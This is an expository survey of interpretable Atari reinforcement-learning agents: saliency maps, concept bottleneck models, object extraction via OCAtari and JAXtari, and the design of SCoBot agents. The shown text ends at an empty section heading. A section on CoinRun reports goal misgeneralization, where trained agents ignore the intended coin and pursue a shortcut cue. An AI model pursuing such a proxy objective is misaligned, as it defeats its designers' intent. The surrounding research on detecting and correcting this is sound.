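# Object-centric representations and concept bottlenecks for interpretable Atari agents

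## Atari agents, saliency maps and concept bottlenecks

Object-centric representations and concept bottlenecks are two techniques for building game-playing programs whose decisions people can understand. An object-centric representation describes a video game frame as a list of objects, each with properties such as class, position and size, instead of a grid of coloured pixels. A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named quantities, such as the distance between a paddle and a ball, through which all information must pass before the program chooses an action. Researchers have combined the two mainly on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. They want to improve on saliency maps, the usual way of explaining such programs, because these maps only mark the parts of the screen that matter to a program's decisions.

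### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced ALE, the free software framework that the games come from, which is built on an existing Atari emulator. ALE turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program (the "agent") acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does, without being shown the right moves. In ALE the agent observes a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high in up to 128 colours, picks one of 18 joystick actions, and usually receives the change in the game score as its reward. The console's working memory is 128 bytes, small enough that researchers have since worked out where many games store the positions of their objects.

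Bellemare and colleagues wanted test problems that were varied, interesting to people, and free of experimenter bias. Atari games helped avoid that bias because other people had designed them decades earlier. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reproduces a count in which researchers use the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) more than the next eight reinforcement learning benchmarks combined.

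Object-based input dates from the start of research on Atari agents. DISCO, one of the five input formats that Bellemare and colleagues tried, subtracted the background, detected objects, sorted them into classes and encoded their positions and velocities. It performed worse than the other learning methods, and its performance dropped sharply on games that its designers had not used for tuning. Feeding the agent the raw memory bits did not beat the screen-based formats either. A list of objects therefore helps only if the extraction works and the information is in a form the learner can use.

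### Agents that learn from pixels

The next year, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced hand-made features with a neural network that works directly from the screen, and this approach took over. An agent whose network maps raw frames to actions is called a pixel agent. The paper's agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), takes the last four frames as a single stacked input, with each frame shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The frames are stacked because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

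For each possible action $a$ in a situation $s$, DQN outputs an estimate of $Q^*(s,a)$, the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. Training pushes the estimates towards agreement with the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next situation and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. In words, the value of an action is what it earns now plus the value of the best move available next. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random moves for exploration. It learns from randomly drawn memories of past play, since consecutive frames resemble each other too closely to make good training data.

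Most of the agents discussed below learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. A PPO network outputs the probability of each action directly. When an action turns out better than expected, training raises its probability, and when it turns out worse, training lowers it. The danger is that one batch of lucky games drags the policy a long way in a bad direction. PPO therefore compares the new probability of each action with the old one, as a ratio $r_t$, and maximises the average, over many moves, of

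$$L_t = \begin{cases} \hat{A}_t \cdot \min(r_t,\ 1+\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat{A}_t \ge 0 \\ \hat{A}_t \cdot \max(r_t,\ 1-\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat{A}_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the action was than expected. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the network gains nothing by making a good action more than 20 per cent likelier in one round of updates. Delfosse and colleagues trained both their pixel agents and their concept-based agents with PPO, so differences between the two come mostly from what the agent gets as input and much less from how it learns.

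Raw scores do not compare across games, because one game hands out points by the thousand and another by the goal. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Random play gets 0 and the reference human gets 100. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, used this scale to report that a later DQN passed 75 per cent of the level of a professional games tester in more than half of 49 games. The pixel agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained show how the formula behaves:

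| Game | Random | Human | Pixel agent | Normalised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 105 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 790 | 25 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 20,182 | 837.3 | 4 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 90.3 | 2,148 |

The Boxing figure is correct. It is so large because the reference human barely beat random play, which makes the denominator tiny, and Boxing therefore dominates any plain average that includes it. Normalised scores also depend on which human is used as the reference. The beginner whom Bellemare and colleagues tested on Seaquest averaged 156 points, compared with 20,182 for the human in the table. A normalised score is useful for comparing two agents on the same game but is a rather poor measure of "human level".

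### What a saliency map shows

No score reveals how the agent earned it. Saliency maps are the standard attempt to find out. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, gave the method a form that suits Atari. Their procedure blurs a small patch of the frame, runs the network again, and measures how far the output has moved:

$$S(i,j) \propto \left\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(\Phi(I,i,j)) \right\rVert^2$$

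Here $I$ is the original frame, $\Phi(I,i,j)$ is the frame with a blur centred on pixel $(i,j)$, and $\pi$ is the network's output over actions. Repeating the calculation across the frame gives a heat map, drawn in blue over the game. A second map, in red, shows the blur's effect on the network's estimate of how well the game is going. Other methods compute the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, or cover a whole object with the background colour.

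A saliency map shows which pixels an agent responds to, but not which property of an object, or which relation between objects, the agent uses. If blurring the ball in Pong changes an agent's output, the map highlights the ball. But the blur disturbs the ball's height, colour and distance from the paddle all at once, so the map can't show which of these mattered. An agent that lines its paddle up with the ball and one that just waits for a ball to appear before moving could both produce the same bright spot.

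Researchers often use saliency maps to explain what an agent is doing without testing the explanation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents that researchers had drawn from saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. They then tested some typical claims by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, a map had highlighted a gap in the brick wall, as if the agent were aiming at it, but when they moved the wall sideways the highlight did not reliably follow. In Amidar, a maze game, changing the displayed score made the agent play worse, while the map stayed much the same. They concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but should not be used to confirm them. The experiments cover two games and one training method, so they do not show that every saliency map misleads, only that a plausible interpretation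 of one needs a separate test.

Researchers have since made saliency maps more systematic. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which the saliency maps of PPO agents on Atari came to resemble human gaze as the agents trained and their play improved. This is decent evidence of which parts of the screen the agents depend on, but it does not settle which properties of those parts they use, since a person and a network can depend on the same pixels for different reasons.

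### Shortcuts and the CoinRun agent

This matters because a high score doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned the game its designers had in mind. An agent may instead learn a shortcut, relying on a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task is about. The policy then fails when the cue no longer predicts the right action.

The standard example of goal misgeneralization is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained pixel agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them with the coin moved elsewhere. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the reward the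 designers meant the intended objective, and the one the agent appears to pursue the behavioural objective. Here, a policy is misaligned when it stays capable but the two objectives differ. An agent that falls into a pit in an unfamiliar level is not misaligned in this sense, because it has not stayed capable.

Ordinary scores can hide this even on the altered levels. In a follow-up, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent still collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, so the standard agent probably got most of its coins only because they were in its path.

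The shortcut in CoinRun, where the coin sits at the far right of the level by default, is easy to fix once someone knows about it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But both fixes require someone to suspect that the coin's position is the problem, and the experimenters found the shortcut because they looked for it by moving the coin. Shortcuts can go unnoticed in games where nobody looks for them, and Delfosse and colleagues report finding a previously unknown one in Pong.

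A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows why saliency maps are poorly suited to detecting which goal an agent has learned. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned the colour and not the shape. During training, colour and shape occupied the same pixels, so a saliency map highlighting the yellow line would have fit either explanation.

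### The concept bottleneck model

An alternative to explaining a network after the fact is to build it so that it must compute named quantities and base its predictions on them. The idea is older, but the Atari work borrows its form from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). The first part of the model, $g$, maps the input $x$ to a list of concepts $c$ that people have chosen in advance. The second part, $f$, maps the concepts to the output $y$. The prediction is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, so $f$ never receives the input itself.

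One of their two tasks was to identify the species of a bird from a photograph, with 200 species to choose from and 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, as the concepts. In a toy version with made-up numbers, $f$ scores "crow" as twice the value for black wings plus the value for a thick beak, and "sparrow" as twice the value for brown wings. Strong sunlight in a photo of a crow leads $g$ to output 0.2 for black wings, 0.8 for brown wings and 0.9 for a thick beak. Crow scores 1.3 and sparrow scores 1.6, so the model gets the bird wrong. A person looking at the concept values can see that the wing colour is wrong, so she sets black wings to 1 and brown wings to 0. When $f$ runs again, crow scores 2.9 and sparrow scores 0. She can make this correction without knowing anything about pixels or network weights, or even recognising the species.

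Koh and colleagues' other task was grading arthritis in knee x-rays. Replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. These tests used the dataset's labels in place of an expert's corrections, and the bird results assume an expert who makes no mistakes.

On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did as well as an ordinary network or slightly better. On the birds, the ordinary network had an error rate of 17.5 per cent, against 19.9 per cent for a bottleneck model that learned $g$ and $f$ together and about 24 per cent for models that learned them separately. The bottleneck models were somewhat less vulnerable to shortcuts. When Koh and colleagues gave each species its own kind of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the ordinary network's error rose to 63 per cent, while the bottleneck models'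 error was between 48 and 50 per cent. They warn that this advantage depends on the choice of concepts.

Whether a concept matches its name depends on how the model was trained. When Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray model with too much weight on the final answer, its concepts drifted away from what the labels meant, and inserting the true values made its predictions slightly worse. If the network also has a direct path from input to output, it may get the same information through that path, so correcting a concept no longer has a clear effect on the prediction. Training also requires someone to label the concepts, which is a lot of work for thousands of photographs.

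Concept labels are easier to get for Atari games than for bird pictures, because software can read many object positions from the console's memory. The concepts are harder, though, because a bird's wing colour is visible in a single still picture, while a good move in Pong depends on where the ball is relative to the paddle and where it is heading. Delfosse and colleagues' successive concept-bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, add a layer of such relations between the objects and the action. Whether this approach is worthwhile depends on what people can learn from it that a saliency map would hide, and on whether changing a concept really corrects the agent's behaviour. It also depends on any loss in game score and on the computing time and human effort required.

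## Extracting objects from the game's memory and screen

A SCoBot needs the positions of a paddle and a ball to compute the distance between them. The object extractor supplies these positions by turning each frame, or the contents of the console's memory at that moment, into an object-centric state, which is a list of objects with their properties. The extractor's mistakes affect every later step. If it misses a missile, no concept can refer to that missile, and a person who reads the concepts will not find out that anything is missing.

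### Template matching and object saliency maps

Some early attempts added information about objects to a pixel agent's input while keeping the pixels. In *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018) made small template pictures of each kind of object by hand. They located objects by template matching, which slides each template across the frame and marks the places that resemble it. For each kind of object, they added an "object channel" to the agent's input, a grid the size of the frame with 1 wherever a pixel belongs to such an object and 0 everywhere else. A frame of Ms. Pac-Man would reach the network as its usual colour layers plus a layer for ghosts, a layer for fruit and so on.

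Li and colleagues tried this on five games, which they chose because the objects are easy to tell apart, and reported scores 1 to 20 per cent above those of the best existing methods. But the network still received the whole picture, so the channels did not limit what it could base a decision on.

Their second idea, the object saliency map, was aimed at explanation. It covers one object at a time with the background colour and measures how far the agent's estimate of future reward changes:

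$$w_o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_{-o},a)$$

Here $s$ is the original frame, $s_{-o}$ is the frame with object $o$ painted over, and $a$ is the action the agent chose. Suppose an agent values moving right at 10. Painting over a nearby ghost raises the value to 14, so the ghost gets $w = -4$ and counts as bad. Painting over a cherry lowers the value to 7, so the cherry gets $w = +3$ and counts as good. Unlike a blurred patch on a heat map, each score has a sign and belongs to a particular object, but neither method identifies which property of the object mattered.

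Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, tested whether people could use such maps. They showed 40 participants five-second clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, each followed by three frames of an object saliency map, and asked whether the map came from that clip. Half of the maps did. In the other half, Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so participants could not answer from his location alone. They were right 61.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and improved from 56.5 per cent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 per cent in the second. The maps therefore held some usable information about what the agent was doing, though not a lot, and matching a map to a clip is easier than working out why the agent moved.

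### Labelled memory positions

Template matching can find only what the console has drawn. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah et al., 2019) uses the console's memory instead. ALE exposes all 128 bytes of this working memory (RAM) at every step, but doesn't provide a description of the game state. The original programmers had to store object locations, the clock and the current room somewhere in those bytes. Anand and colleagues found and verified the important variables for 22 games and built the Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI), a wrapper that labels each frame with their values.

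The AtariARI labels were made to test neural networks that learn to summarise frames without supervision. For each variable, such as the height of the ball, a linear classifier is trained to predict it from the network's summary. If the classifier succeeds, the summary contains the variable in an accessible form. The test doesn't require a complete description of the game, and AtariARI doesn't always give one. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) judged that the labels for six of the 22 games leave out something a player needs. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air and rescue divers, the labels omit both the oxygen bar and the divers.

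### OCAtari's vision method

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues built the OCAtari wrapper to provide complete object lists. It runs the ordinary ALE games with the same commands and maintains a list of objects alongside each frame. It can produce the list from the screen, using the vision extraction method (VEM), or from memory, using the RAM extraction method (REM).

Atari's developers had little memory to work with, so most objects use a small set of fixed colours. For each class of object, VEM selects the pixels of the right colour and then discards those in places where that class never appears.

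A frame of Pong contains five objects: the ball, two paddles and two scores. The enemy's paddle and the scores share a colour, orange in the paper's illustration, so colour alone cannot separate them. Selecting the orange pixels picks out both the digits at the top of the screen and the paddle on the left. However, the paddles always stay inside the white boundary lines, which exclude the scores, and the enemy's paddle stays in its own strip of the court. VEM therefore ignores orange pixels outside that strip and draws a box around the rest to mark the enemy's paddle.

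The resulting record might contain the class "enemy", x = 16, y = 98, width 4, height 15 and the colour orange (the numbers are illustrative). Every object in OCAtari has a class, a position, a size and a colour. Some have additional fields, such as an orientation for the skier in Skiing and a value for scores and oxygen bars.

OCAtari separates score displays and life counters from the objects in play, and a single setting removes them from the object list. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues remark that a learning agent should be able to ignore such displays by itself. But Atrey and colleagues found that an Amidar agent played worse when they changed the displayed score, so it evidently had not learned to ignore it. The setting is useful because an agent that never receives the score cannot learn to depend on it.

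### Decoding the console's memory

REM produces the same kind of list from the 128 bytes. It has to decode the bytes as well as locate them, because they often don't hold quantities a person would recognise. A single byte may encode an object's class, orientation and offset from an anchor point. In Riverraid, a shooting game set above a river, REM adds an offset to get the player's position and reconstructs the positions of other objects from a grid. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders between platforms, several bytes together determine the player's position, and some of them encode height as a category.

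Suppose that one byte in Kangaroo held the current floor number and another held the progress of a jump. (This is a simplified example, not the game's actual layout.) Neither byte would be a vertical position, but a program that knew how both were encoded could calculate one from them. A policy that jumps whenever byte 17 exceeds 84 is explicit, but a human reader can't tell what it means. She could check the same policy if it were written in terms of the kangaroo's height above a platform. OCAtari's main addition to AtariARI is this conversion of raw byte values into object properties.

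Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues worked out the encodings in two ways. They had people, random players and DQN agents play each game while VEM tracked the objects on the screen, and then calculated which bytes correlated with which properties. For example, a byte that rises and falls with the ball's x-coordinate is a good candidate for encoding it. They could also change a byte and watch what happened on the screen. The second test is more convincing because two bytes can change together when only one of them controls the ball, and only overwriting that one makes the ball jump.

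VEM and REM differ in how they handle objects that the screen doesn't show. VEM builds its list from scratch for each frame, so it loses a ghost that blinks off for a frame and may lose a fish hidden behind another object. REM keeps tracking the ghost while it is invisible. This matters in the next stage of the pipeline, where an agent has to match an object across consecutive frames to know how fast it is moving.

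Because REM reads objects from memory, it can also list ones that no human player could know were there. Demon Attack stores enemies in memory before they appear, and Yars' Revenge makes shields invisible without deleting them. This hidden information may give an agent that learns from REM an advantage over a pixel agent, separate from any benefit of named objects. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues looked for bytes that mark which objects are active and used them to remove inactive ones, which reduces the problem in many games without eliminating it.

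REM is also about 50 times faster than VEM on average, because it performs a few simple operations on 128 numbers, while VEM filters the whole image for each class of object. This makes REM the practical choice for training agents, which takes millions of frames. VEM is better suited to preparing datasets for image-based detectors, which should be evaluated only on visible objects. When the OCAtari paper appeared, VEM covered 46 games and REM covered 44.

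### How well the two methods agree

To validate REM, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues let a random player, a DQN agent and, where one was available, an agent of a third type called C51 each play 500 frames of every game. They ran both extraction methods on the same frames and counted a detection as correct if the two methods placed the centre of the object within 5 pixels of each other. From these matches they computed

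$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{objects listed by REM}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{objects listed by VEM}}$$

and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high. Low precision means that REM lists objects that VEM does not find, and low recall means the reverse. They also measured how far the boxes overlap, as the shared area divided by the total area that the two boxes cover. That measure is harsh on tiny objects. If a ball is 2 pixels wide, an error of one pixel sideways cuts the overlap to a third, which is why they added the 5-pixel criterion.

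These are some of the results for frames that DQN agents played:

| Game | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 99.5 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Pong | 94.3 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Kangaroo | 98.3 | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| Space Invaders | 90.6 | 95.9 | 93.1 |
| Seaquest | 91.5 | 81.3 | 86.1 |
| MsPacman | 72.1 | 99.3 | 83.6 |
| Alien | 51.2 | 97.2 | 67.1 |
| Gopher | 98.3 | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| Mean over all games | 88.9 | 92.3 | 89.7 |

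Some of the low figures are not really errors in REM. The ghosts in MsPacman blink, so REM lists them in frames where VEM can't detect them, which lowers precision. After a player dies, many games stop drawing certain objects for a few frames but leave the memory unchanged. This disagreement is harmless because the agent can't act during those frames. VEM also makes mistakes, such as detecting explosion particles as an object.

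The overall figures can be misleadingly high, however, because they include things that hardly ever change, such as scores and logos, so the results for single classes are more useful. In Space Invaders, the F1 score is 99.2 per cent for aliens but only 42.6 per cent for bullets. In Seaquest, the class labelled "enemy" has a precision of 57.8 per cent. Even in Pong, the ball has a precision of 76.0 per cent, although VEM never finds a ball that REM lacks. Small, fast objects are the hardest to match, and they are often the ones an agent has to hit or avoid. Anyone explaining an agent's decisions through its object list should check the results for the classes those decisions depend on before trusting the game's average.

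A bigger reservation is that the F1 scores measure how closely REM agrees with VEM, not how accurate it is against human labels. VEM is also a program, and it relies on colours and position rules that people wrote. Li and colleagues, by contrast, checked their template matching against objects they had labelled in 100 frames of each game. REM and VEM are also not independent, because the developers used VEM's detections to find REM's encodings. If VEM consistently put an object in the wrong place, the same mistake could have been built into REM, and the two would still agree.

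That probably hasn't happened on a large scale. Altering a byte and watching the screen tests REM without relying on VEM, and agents that received only REM's positions learned to play the eight games on which the developers trained them. SPACE, a neural network that has to discover objects in the pixels by itself, agrees with VEM far less than REM does. But the scores are evidence that REM is consistent, and a moderate amount of hand-labelling would have made a stronger case that it is correct.

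The 500 frames also cover only the parts of a game that the agent reaches. REM scores 100 per cent on Montezuma's Revenge with the DQN agent, but the game is a maze of rooms, and the score applies only to those the agent entered in ordinary play. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that such agents are not good enough to reach every level of this game or of Kangaroo. For the dataset of labelled frames released with OCAtari, they therefore altered the memory so that agents start in different parts of the game.

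### What the object list leaves out

Extracting objects requires a definition of what counts as one. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues define objects as elements that are small relative to the agent and that the agent can interact with. Fixed scenery, such as the walls in Pong and the maze in MsPacman, belongs to the background.

The omission is harmless in Pong because the walls never move, the ball always bounces off them in the same way, and an agent can learn this from experience. In MsPacman, the maze determines which moves are possible. Suppose the list puts a ghost 20 pixels to the left of Pac-Man. At that distance, he should run if there is an open corridor between them, but he may be quite safe if there is a wall.

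REM can't fill this gap, because the memory contains no information about the maze. Since the maze stays the same, an agent could in principle learn where the walls are from coordinates alone, but it would then store the maze in its weights, with no "wall" concept for a person to inspect. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues considered writing the maze in by hand but had not found a suitable way to represent it. OCAtari also supplies the ordinary picture along with the list, so a network could take both, but then information could reach the decision without passing through named objects, which the bottleneck is meant to prevent.

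The classes evaluated in the paper for MsPacman are the player, ghosts, fruit, lives and score. They leave out the pellets as well as the maze, even though the aim of the game is to eat all the pellets. An agent restricted to these classes could learn to avoid ghosts and fetch fruit, but it would have to collect the pellets from memory or by chance.

The boundary between object and background also varies from game to game. Kangaroo's object list includes platforms and ladders, which are as static as any maze, and Pitfall's includes walls. This is reasonable, because an agent could hardly play a climbing game without knowing where the ladders are, but the object list therefore reflects human judgement about what each game requires. These judgements can include small mistakes. REM finds exactly 75 per cent of the platforms that VEM finds in Kangaroo, whichever agent is playing, which suggests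 that REM's list omits one platform in four.

### Rewriting the games in JAXtari

Most of these difficulties come from having to work out a game's contents from the outside. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) instead rewrites the games from scratch in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical programs to run on graphics processors (GPUs). It uses no emulator and no original game code. Each game's physics, collisions and scoring rules are new code that anyone can read.

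In such a game the object list needs no decoding, because the program already stores the ball's position and velocity as named variables to calculate the next frame. JAXtari passes these variables to the agent directly. It also limits the list to objects on the screen and leaves out internal variables such as the countdown until an enemy reappears, which addresses the unfair advantage that REM can give. The maze should be easier to handle too, since code that stops Pac-Man at a wall must contain the wall in some form, but someone still has to choose how to present it to the agent. Because the source is open, researchers can also change a game's rules in a few lines, whereas the earlier HackAtari suite had to overwrite the emulator's memory.

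JAXtari supports 45 games, fewer than the 57 that researchers typically use, and its developers benchmarked 15 of the 45. Rewriting a game takes much more labour than wrapping an existing one.

JAXtari runs the 15 games on a single GPU at a million steps per second or more, compared with at most 360,000 for the fastest emulator-based alternative, which ran on processors with 256 threads. Simple games such as Pong pass 100 million steps per second when the agent takes object lists, because the program can skip drawing the picture. Training a PPO agent for 100 million steps took 32 minutes on average from pixels and 8 minutes from objects. OCAtari had to compute the object list in addition to running the game, but in JAXtari the list takes less compute than any other available input.

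The price is that these are no longer the original games. JAXtari removes the question of whether the extractor has read the state correctly, but it raises the question of whether the new game behaves like the old one. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues checked this in four stages:

1. A language model compiled a specification of each game from official documentation and the original manuals.
2. A second model compared the code with the specification in both directions, looking for rules that the code lacked and for code that no rule explained.
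3. People reviewed the results and played the two versions side by side.
4. PPO agents trained on both versions, so that the developers could compare how they learned.

In Frostbite, for example, the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, and reversing a floe's direction normally removes one block from the igloo. The second model flagged code that let the player reverse floes without losing a block once the igloo was complete, which the specification didn't mention. A person then tried this in the original game and found that it behaves the same way.

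JAXtari's developers claim only that its games are equivalent to the ALE versions as learning tasks. Pixel agents have similar learning curves in both, reach final scores of the same order of magnitude, and fall into the same shortcuts in games such as Kangaroo. This is a fairly loose standard, since an agent that scores 300 in one version and 900 in the other could meet it. Small differences in timing, collisions and random numbers remain, and the developers do not expect an agent trained in one version to work in the other without further training. JAXtari is good for comparing two agents, because both play exactly the same game, but its scores are not directly comparable with ALE scores or with human reference scores measured on the original game.

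## From objects to relations: how a SCoBot is built

Delfosse and colleagues use fixed formulas to calculate the relations between objects before the agent chooses an action. Each named result, such as the vertical distance between the player and the ball, is called a relational concept. A pixel agent's network instead has to compute these relations using its learned weights.

### Three steps from frames to an action

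A SCoBot's policy is a chain of three functions:

$$s_t \xrightarrow{\ \omega\ } \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\ \mu\ } \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\ \rho\ } a_t$$

The state $s_t$ consists of the last few frames. The object extractor $\omega$ turns them into an object-centric state $\Omega_t$. The relation extractor $\mu$ applies a set of functions $\mathcal{F}$ to those objects and outputs a vector of relational concepts $\Gamma_t$, which the action selector $\rho$ maps to an action $a_t$. The policy is therefore $\pi = \rho \circ \mu \circ \omega$. Since $\rho$ never receives the frames, anything that influences the action has to pass through $\Omega_t$ and then $\Gamma_t$, the two successive bottlenecks in the name.

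The three parts differ in how much they learn:

- The object extractor can be a trained detector, but in their main experiments Delfosse and colleagues use OCAtari, whose decoding rules people wrote by hand.
- The relation extractor has no trainable weights. A person chooses the functions in $\mathcal{F}$, and training does not alter them.
- The action selector learns from the game's reward. It starts as a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, which PPO trains, and Delfosse and colleagues then distil it into a decision tree so that people can read this step too.

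The set $\mathcal{F}$ can include the identity function, which passes an object's properties, such as its height on the screen, to the action selector unchanged. These properties also have names, so a person can still inspect everything that passes through the second bottleneck to the action selector.

### Properties and relation functions

For each object in $\Omega_t$, OCAtari supplies the class, position, size, colour and, in some games, orientation. Each object also has its position from the previous step, which serves the same purpose as stacked frames for a DQN agent.

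The following Pong frame has invented coordinates. As on the Atari screen, x increases to the right and y increases downwards.

| Object | Position now | Position one step earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Player (right paddle) | (140, 100) | (140, 100) |
| Ball | (88, 86) | (84, 83) |
| Enemy (left paddle) | (16, 85) | (16, 82) |

Applying the functions that Delfosse and colleagues use to this frame gives the values in the last column:

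| Function | What it computes | Value in the invented frame |
|---|---|---|
| Directed distance | The difference in x and the difference in y, with their signs | Player to ball: −52 and −14 |
| Euclidean distance | The straight-line distance | Player to ball: 53.9 |
| Velocity | The change in position per step, as a vector | Ball: (4, 3) |
| Speed | The length of that vector | Ball: 5 |
| Trajectory | The point on one object's line of travel that is nearest to another object | Ball's line, nearest to player: (128, 116) |
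| Centre | The midpoint between two objects | Player and ball: (114, 93) |
| Colour name | The named colour category that the colour values fall into | Ball: white |
| k nearest objects | Only the k objects closest to the player | For k = 1: the ball |

Part of the resulting concept vector would be

$$\Gamma_t = (\underbrace{-52,\ -14}_{\text{player to ball}},\ \underbrace{-124,\ -15}_{\text{player to enemy}},\ \underbrace{4,\ 3}_{\text{ball velocity}},\ \ldots)$$

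Each entry in the vector means the same thing in every frame. The second entry is always the vertical distance from the player to the ball, so a person can read a rule that uses it without knowing anything about the other entries.

The frame also shows why the list contains more than distances. The ball is 14 pixels above the centre of the paddle, so an agent that used only the vertical distance would move up. It should move down, because the ball is travelling down and to the right and would pass under the paddle. The ball needs 13 steps to cover the 52 pixels to the paddle's column and falls 39 pixels in that time, reaching y = 125, while the paddle is 16 pixels tall and centred at y = 100. The trajectory function gives the correct direction because the point on the ball's line nearest the paddle's centre, at y = 116, is also below the paddle.

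Other functions are useful in other games. The centre function helps in Skiing, where the player has to pass between two flags, and colour matters in MsPacman, where it distinguishes the ghosts that Pac-Man can eat from the ones that kill him.

Someone has to anticipate these needs, and none of the existing functions accounts for the maze walls in MsPacman. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that path-finding methods could eventually do this.

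### Fitting a changing number of objects into a fixed vector

Pong always has one ball and two paddles, but a game like Seaquest has a different number of enemies from one moment to the next. A standard neural network needs an input of fixed length, with the same meaning in each place. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, describe how the SCoBot software handles this:

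1. A person sets a number of slots for each class of object, for example three slots for enemies.
2. In each frame, the software sorts the objects of a class by their distance to the player and assigns them to the slots in that order.
3. If there are more objects than slots, it discards the furthest ones.
4. If there are fewer, every concept that depends on an empty slot gets the value zero.

"Enemy 1" therefore means the nearest enemy at that moment, so it can switch from one submarine or shark to another. This is convenient for a policy, since the nearest enemy is usually the biggest threat, but a person following "enemy 1" over time may see its velocity jump when another enemy becomes the nearest.

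The zeros are more of a problem because a horizontal distance of zero can mean either that an object is directly above or below the player or that it is absent. A network can probably distinguish the two cases by combining several concepts, since a real enemy rarely has zero distance and zero velocity at once. But a person reading a single rule about that distance cannot tell which case it was meant for.

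### How the vector grows

The concept vector has one entry for each output of each function, for every combination of objects the function takes. The number of entries from single-object functions grows in proportion to the number of objects, while the number from two-object functions grows with its square. For three objects, Grandien and colleagues count six ordered pairs for each distance function, because they count player to ball and ball to player separately. They count nine for the trajectory function, which also pairs each object with itself.

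As a rough illustration, take $N$ slots and leave out colour and the properties that pass straight through. Speed and velocity give three numbers per object. Directed distance, Euclidean distance and centre give five numbers per ordered pair. If the trajectory function returns both coordinates of its point, it gives two numbers for each of its $N^2$ combinations. The vector then has

$$m = 3N + 5N(N-1) + 2N^2$$

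entries, which comes to 57 for three objects, 680 for ten and 2,760 for twenty. Much of this is redundant, since the directed distance from the ball to the player is just the distance from the player to the ball with the sign reversed. All 57 numbers in the Pong case come from the current and previous positions of three objects, which are 12 numbers in total.

A concept bottleneck of this kind restricts the agent to information that has a name, but it does not compress that information. It may present it in hundreds of overlapping forms, and a person who wants to read the policy has to know which forms the policy uses. This is one reason Delfosse and colleagues let people prune concepts before training.

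### Computed and predicted concepts

The networks of Koh and colleagues estimate each concept from the image and can get any of them wrong. The relation extractor in a SCoBot only does arithmetic on the object list, so every relational concept is correct if the list is correct.

If the object list is wrong, however, the arithmetic can amplify the error. Suppose the extractor places the ball 3 pixels too high in the invented frame, at 83 instead of 86. The ball now seems to have moved straight to the right, with a velocity of (4, 0), and an agent extrapolating from it would expect the ball at height 83 instead of 125. The 3-pixel error has grown to 42 pixels, and the agent would move the paddle in the wrong direction. The concept values would still look normal to a person reading them.

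### Concept leakage

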